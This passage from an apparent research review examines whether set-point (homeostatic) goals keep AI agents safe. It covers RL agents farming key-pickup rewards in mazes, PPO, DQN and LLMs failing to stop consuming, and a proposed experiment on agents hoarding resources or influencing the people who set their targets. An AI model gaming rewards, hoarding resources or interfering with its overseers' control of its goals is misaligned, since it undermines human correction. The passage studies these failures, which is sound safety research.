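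The comparison rewards give the defenders some support. With normalisation off, none of the agents rewarded for reducing their needs farmed, while all 20 agents that got a fixed bonus for every event did, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. A ceiling therefore seems to have discouraged farming. Agents with a simpler scheme, which rewarded each event only once per episode, did not farm either, and all 20 solved DoorKey. Farming did not persist in KeyCorridor under any setting.

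Metoyer tested 23 hypotheses and published the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded. The main weakness is that every experiment used PPO with nearly the same settings. PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, could matter a lot because the failed agents acted almost at random, but Metoyer did not vary it.

### Learning to stop eating

Standard learners also have trouble with set points they can't tamper with. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents small grid worlds in which agents have to eat and drink neither too little nor too much. Other versions add danger, gold and silver, food that regrows slowly, or a second agent that needs the same food. The agent can observe its internal levels.

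Pihlakas tested PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Each trained for about a million steps and was tried with three network designs. The language model GPT-4o-mini chose actions from a description of the world, with one practice episode and one test episode per task. An agent with hand-written rules served as a benchmark for what was achievable. The table gives average scores on layouts that changed between episodes, using the best network design for each learner.

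| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink with set points, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −182.92 | −183.06 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

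DQN and GPT-4o-mini gathered food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did no better than random actions when food had a set point. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, and the best learner then scored −72.91 on the set-point task.

Some of the agents probably never ate or drank at all, rather than overeating. GPT-4o-mini scored −185.50 with two needs, exactly twice its −92.75 with one, and two of the A2C networks had exactly the same pair of scores on fixed layouts. An agent that ate would reach the food sooner on some layouts than on others, so its average would be unlikely to match so exactly. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that standard learners handle set points badly, but weaker evidence that they take more than they need.

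### Language models with two needs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map in *BioBlue* to test whether language models could manage needs without having to move around. At each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini received its current levels and latest rewards, then stated how much to consume. Each model ran ten 100-step trials on each of four tasks.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single need that drifted at random around its target. With two independent needs, the models often began well but then consumed far too much for one need. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and reached 325 by step 99. That need finished 10,978 units above its target, while the other stayed within a few units. In another trial, the model did well for about 40 steps, then overconsumed and finished 227 units too high. Consuming exactly the current shortfall would have avoided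 both failures.

In a third task, the models had ten units of effort to divide at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. From step 11 onward in one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first goal, ending with totals of 1,076 for that goal and 154 for the other. A hint to balance the goals helped both models considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In the fourth task, where food regrew, one model ate too much for the food to recover well and the other ate less than it could have.

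In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models sometimes stopped correcting a need when it drifted, and rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. One proposed explanation is that language models fall back on maximising a single goal because their training adds up rewards linearly. Another is that they imitate their own earlier actions. The second fits better with a model steadily increasing its portions by five units, since it could see that larger portions were earning worse rewards.

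The two papers describe failures without giving a failure rate, and some trials succeeded throughout. Both models are small and date from 2024, so their errors are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The researchers also showed the models their rewards only as text and did not train them on those rewards, so the tests don't show what training on homeostatic rewards would do.

### Evidence that could settle it

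Defenders of these goals can fairly blame the failures on the learners instead. The reward in Metoyer's mazes favoured solving the task, and a few hand-written rules did well in Pihlakas's worlds. Pihlakas also says that no single design can solve every safety problem. But people will deploy trained agents, so a goal that is safe when pursued perfectly still needs a learner that can pursue it.

None of these experiments lets an agent guard its supplies against future loss or influence the people who choose its set points. Testing for these behaviors would require a long-lived agent. Metoyer's agents started every episode with the same needs, so saving for later episodes would have gained them nothing. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents over one uninterrupted lifetime in which their actions have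 lasting consequences and their objectives compete. They list ten desirable properties for such agents and know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten in one agent.

A useful experiment would train capable agents in a world of this kind, giving some of them set points and others the same objectives without a limit. The researchers could make one gauge inaccurate, announce a change of set point in advance, and vary the chance that stored supplies disappear. They would then measure the harm from the faulty gauge, any attempt to block or provoke the change, and how much each agent hoards. They would need to repeat this with increasingly capable agents. If the defenders are right, hoarding should level off once the agents can meet their needs reliably. If it keeps growing as the agents find easier ways to remove the last small risks, set points would not be limiting the resources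 they seek.
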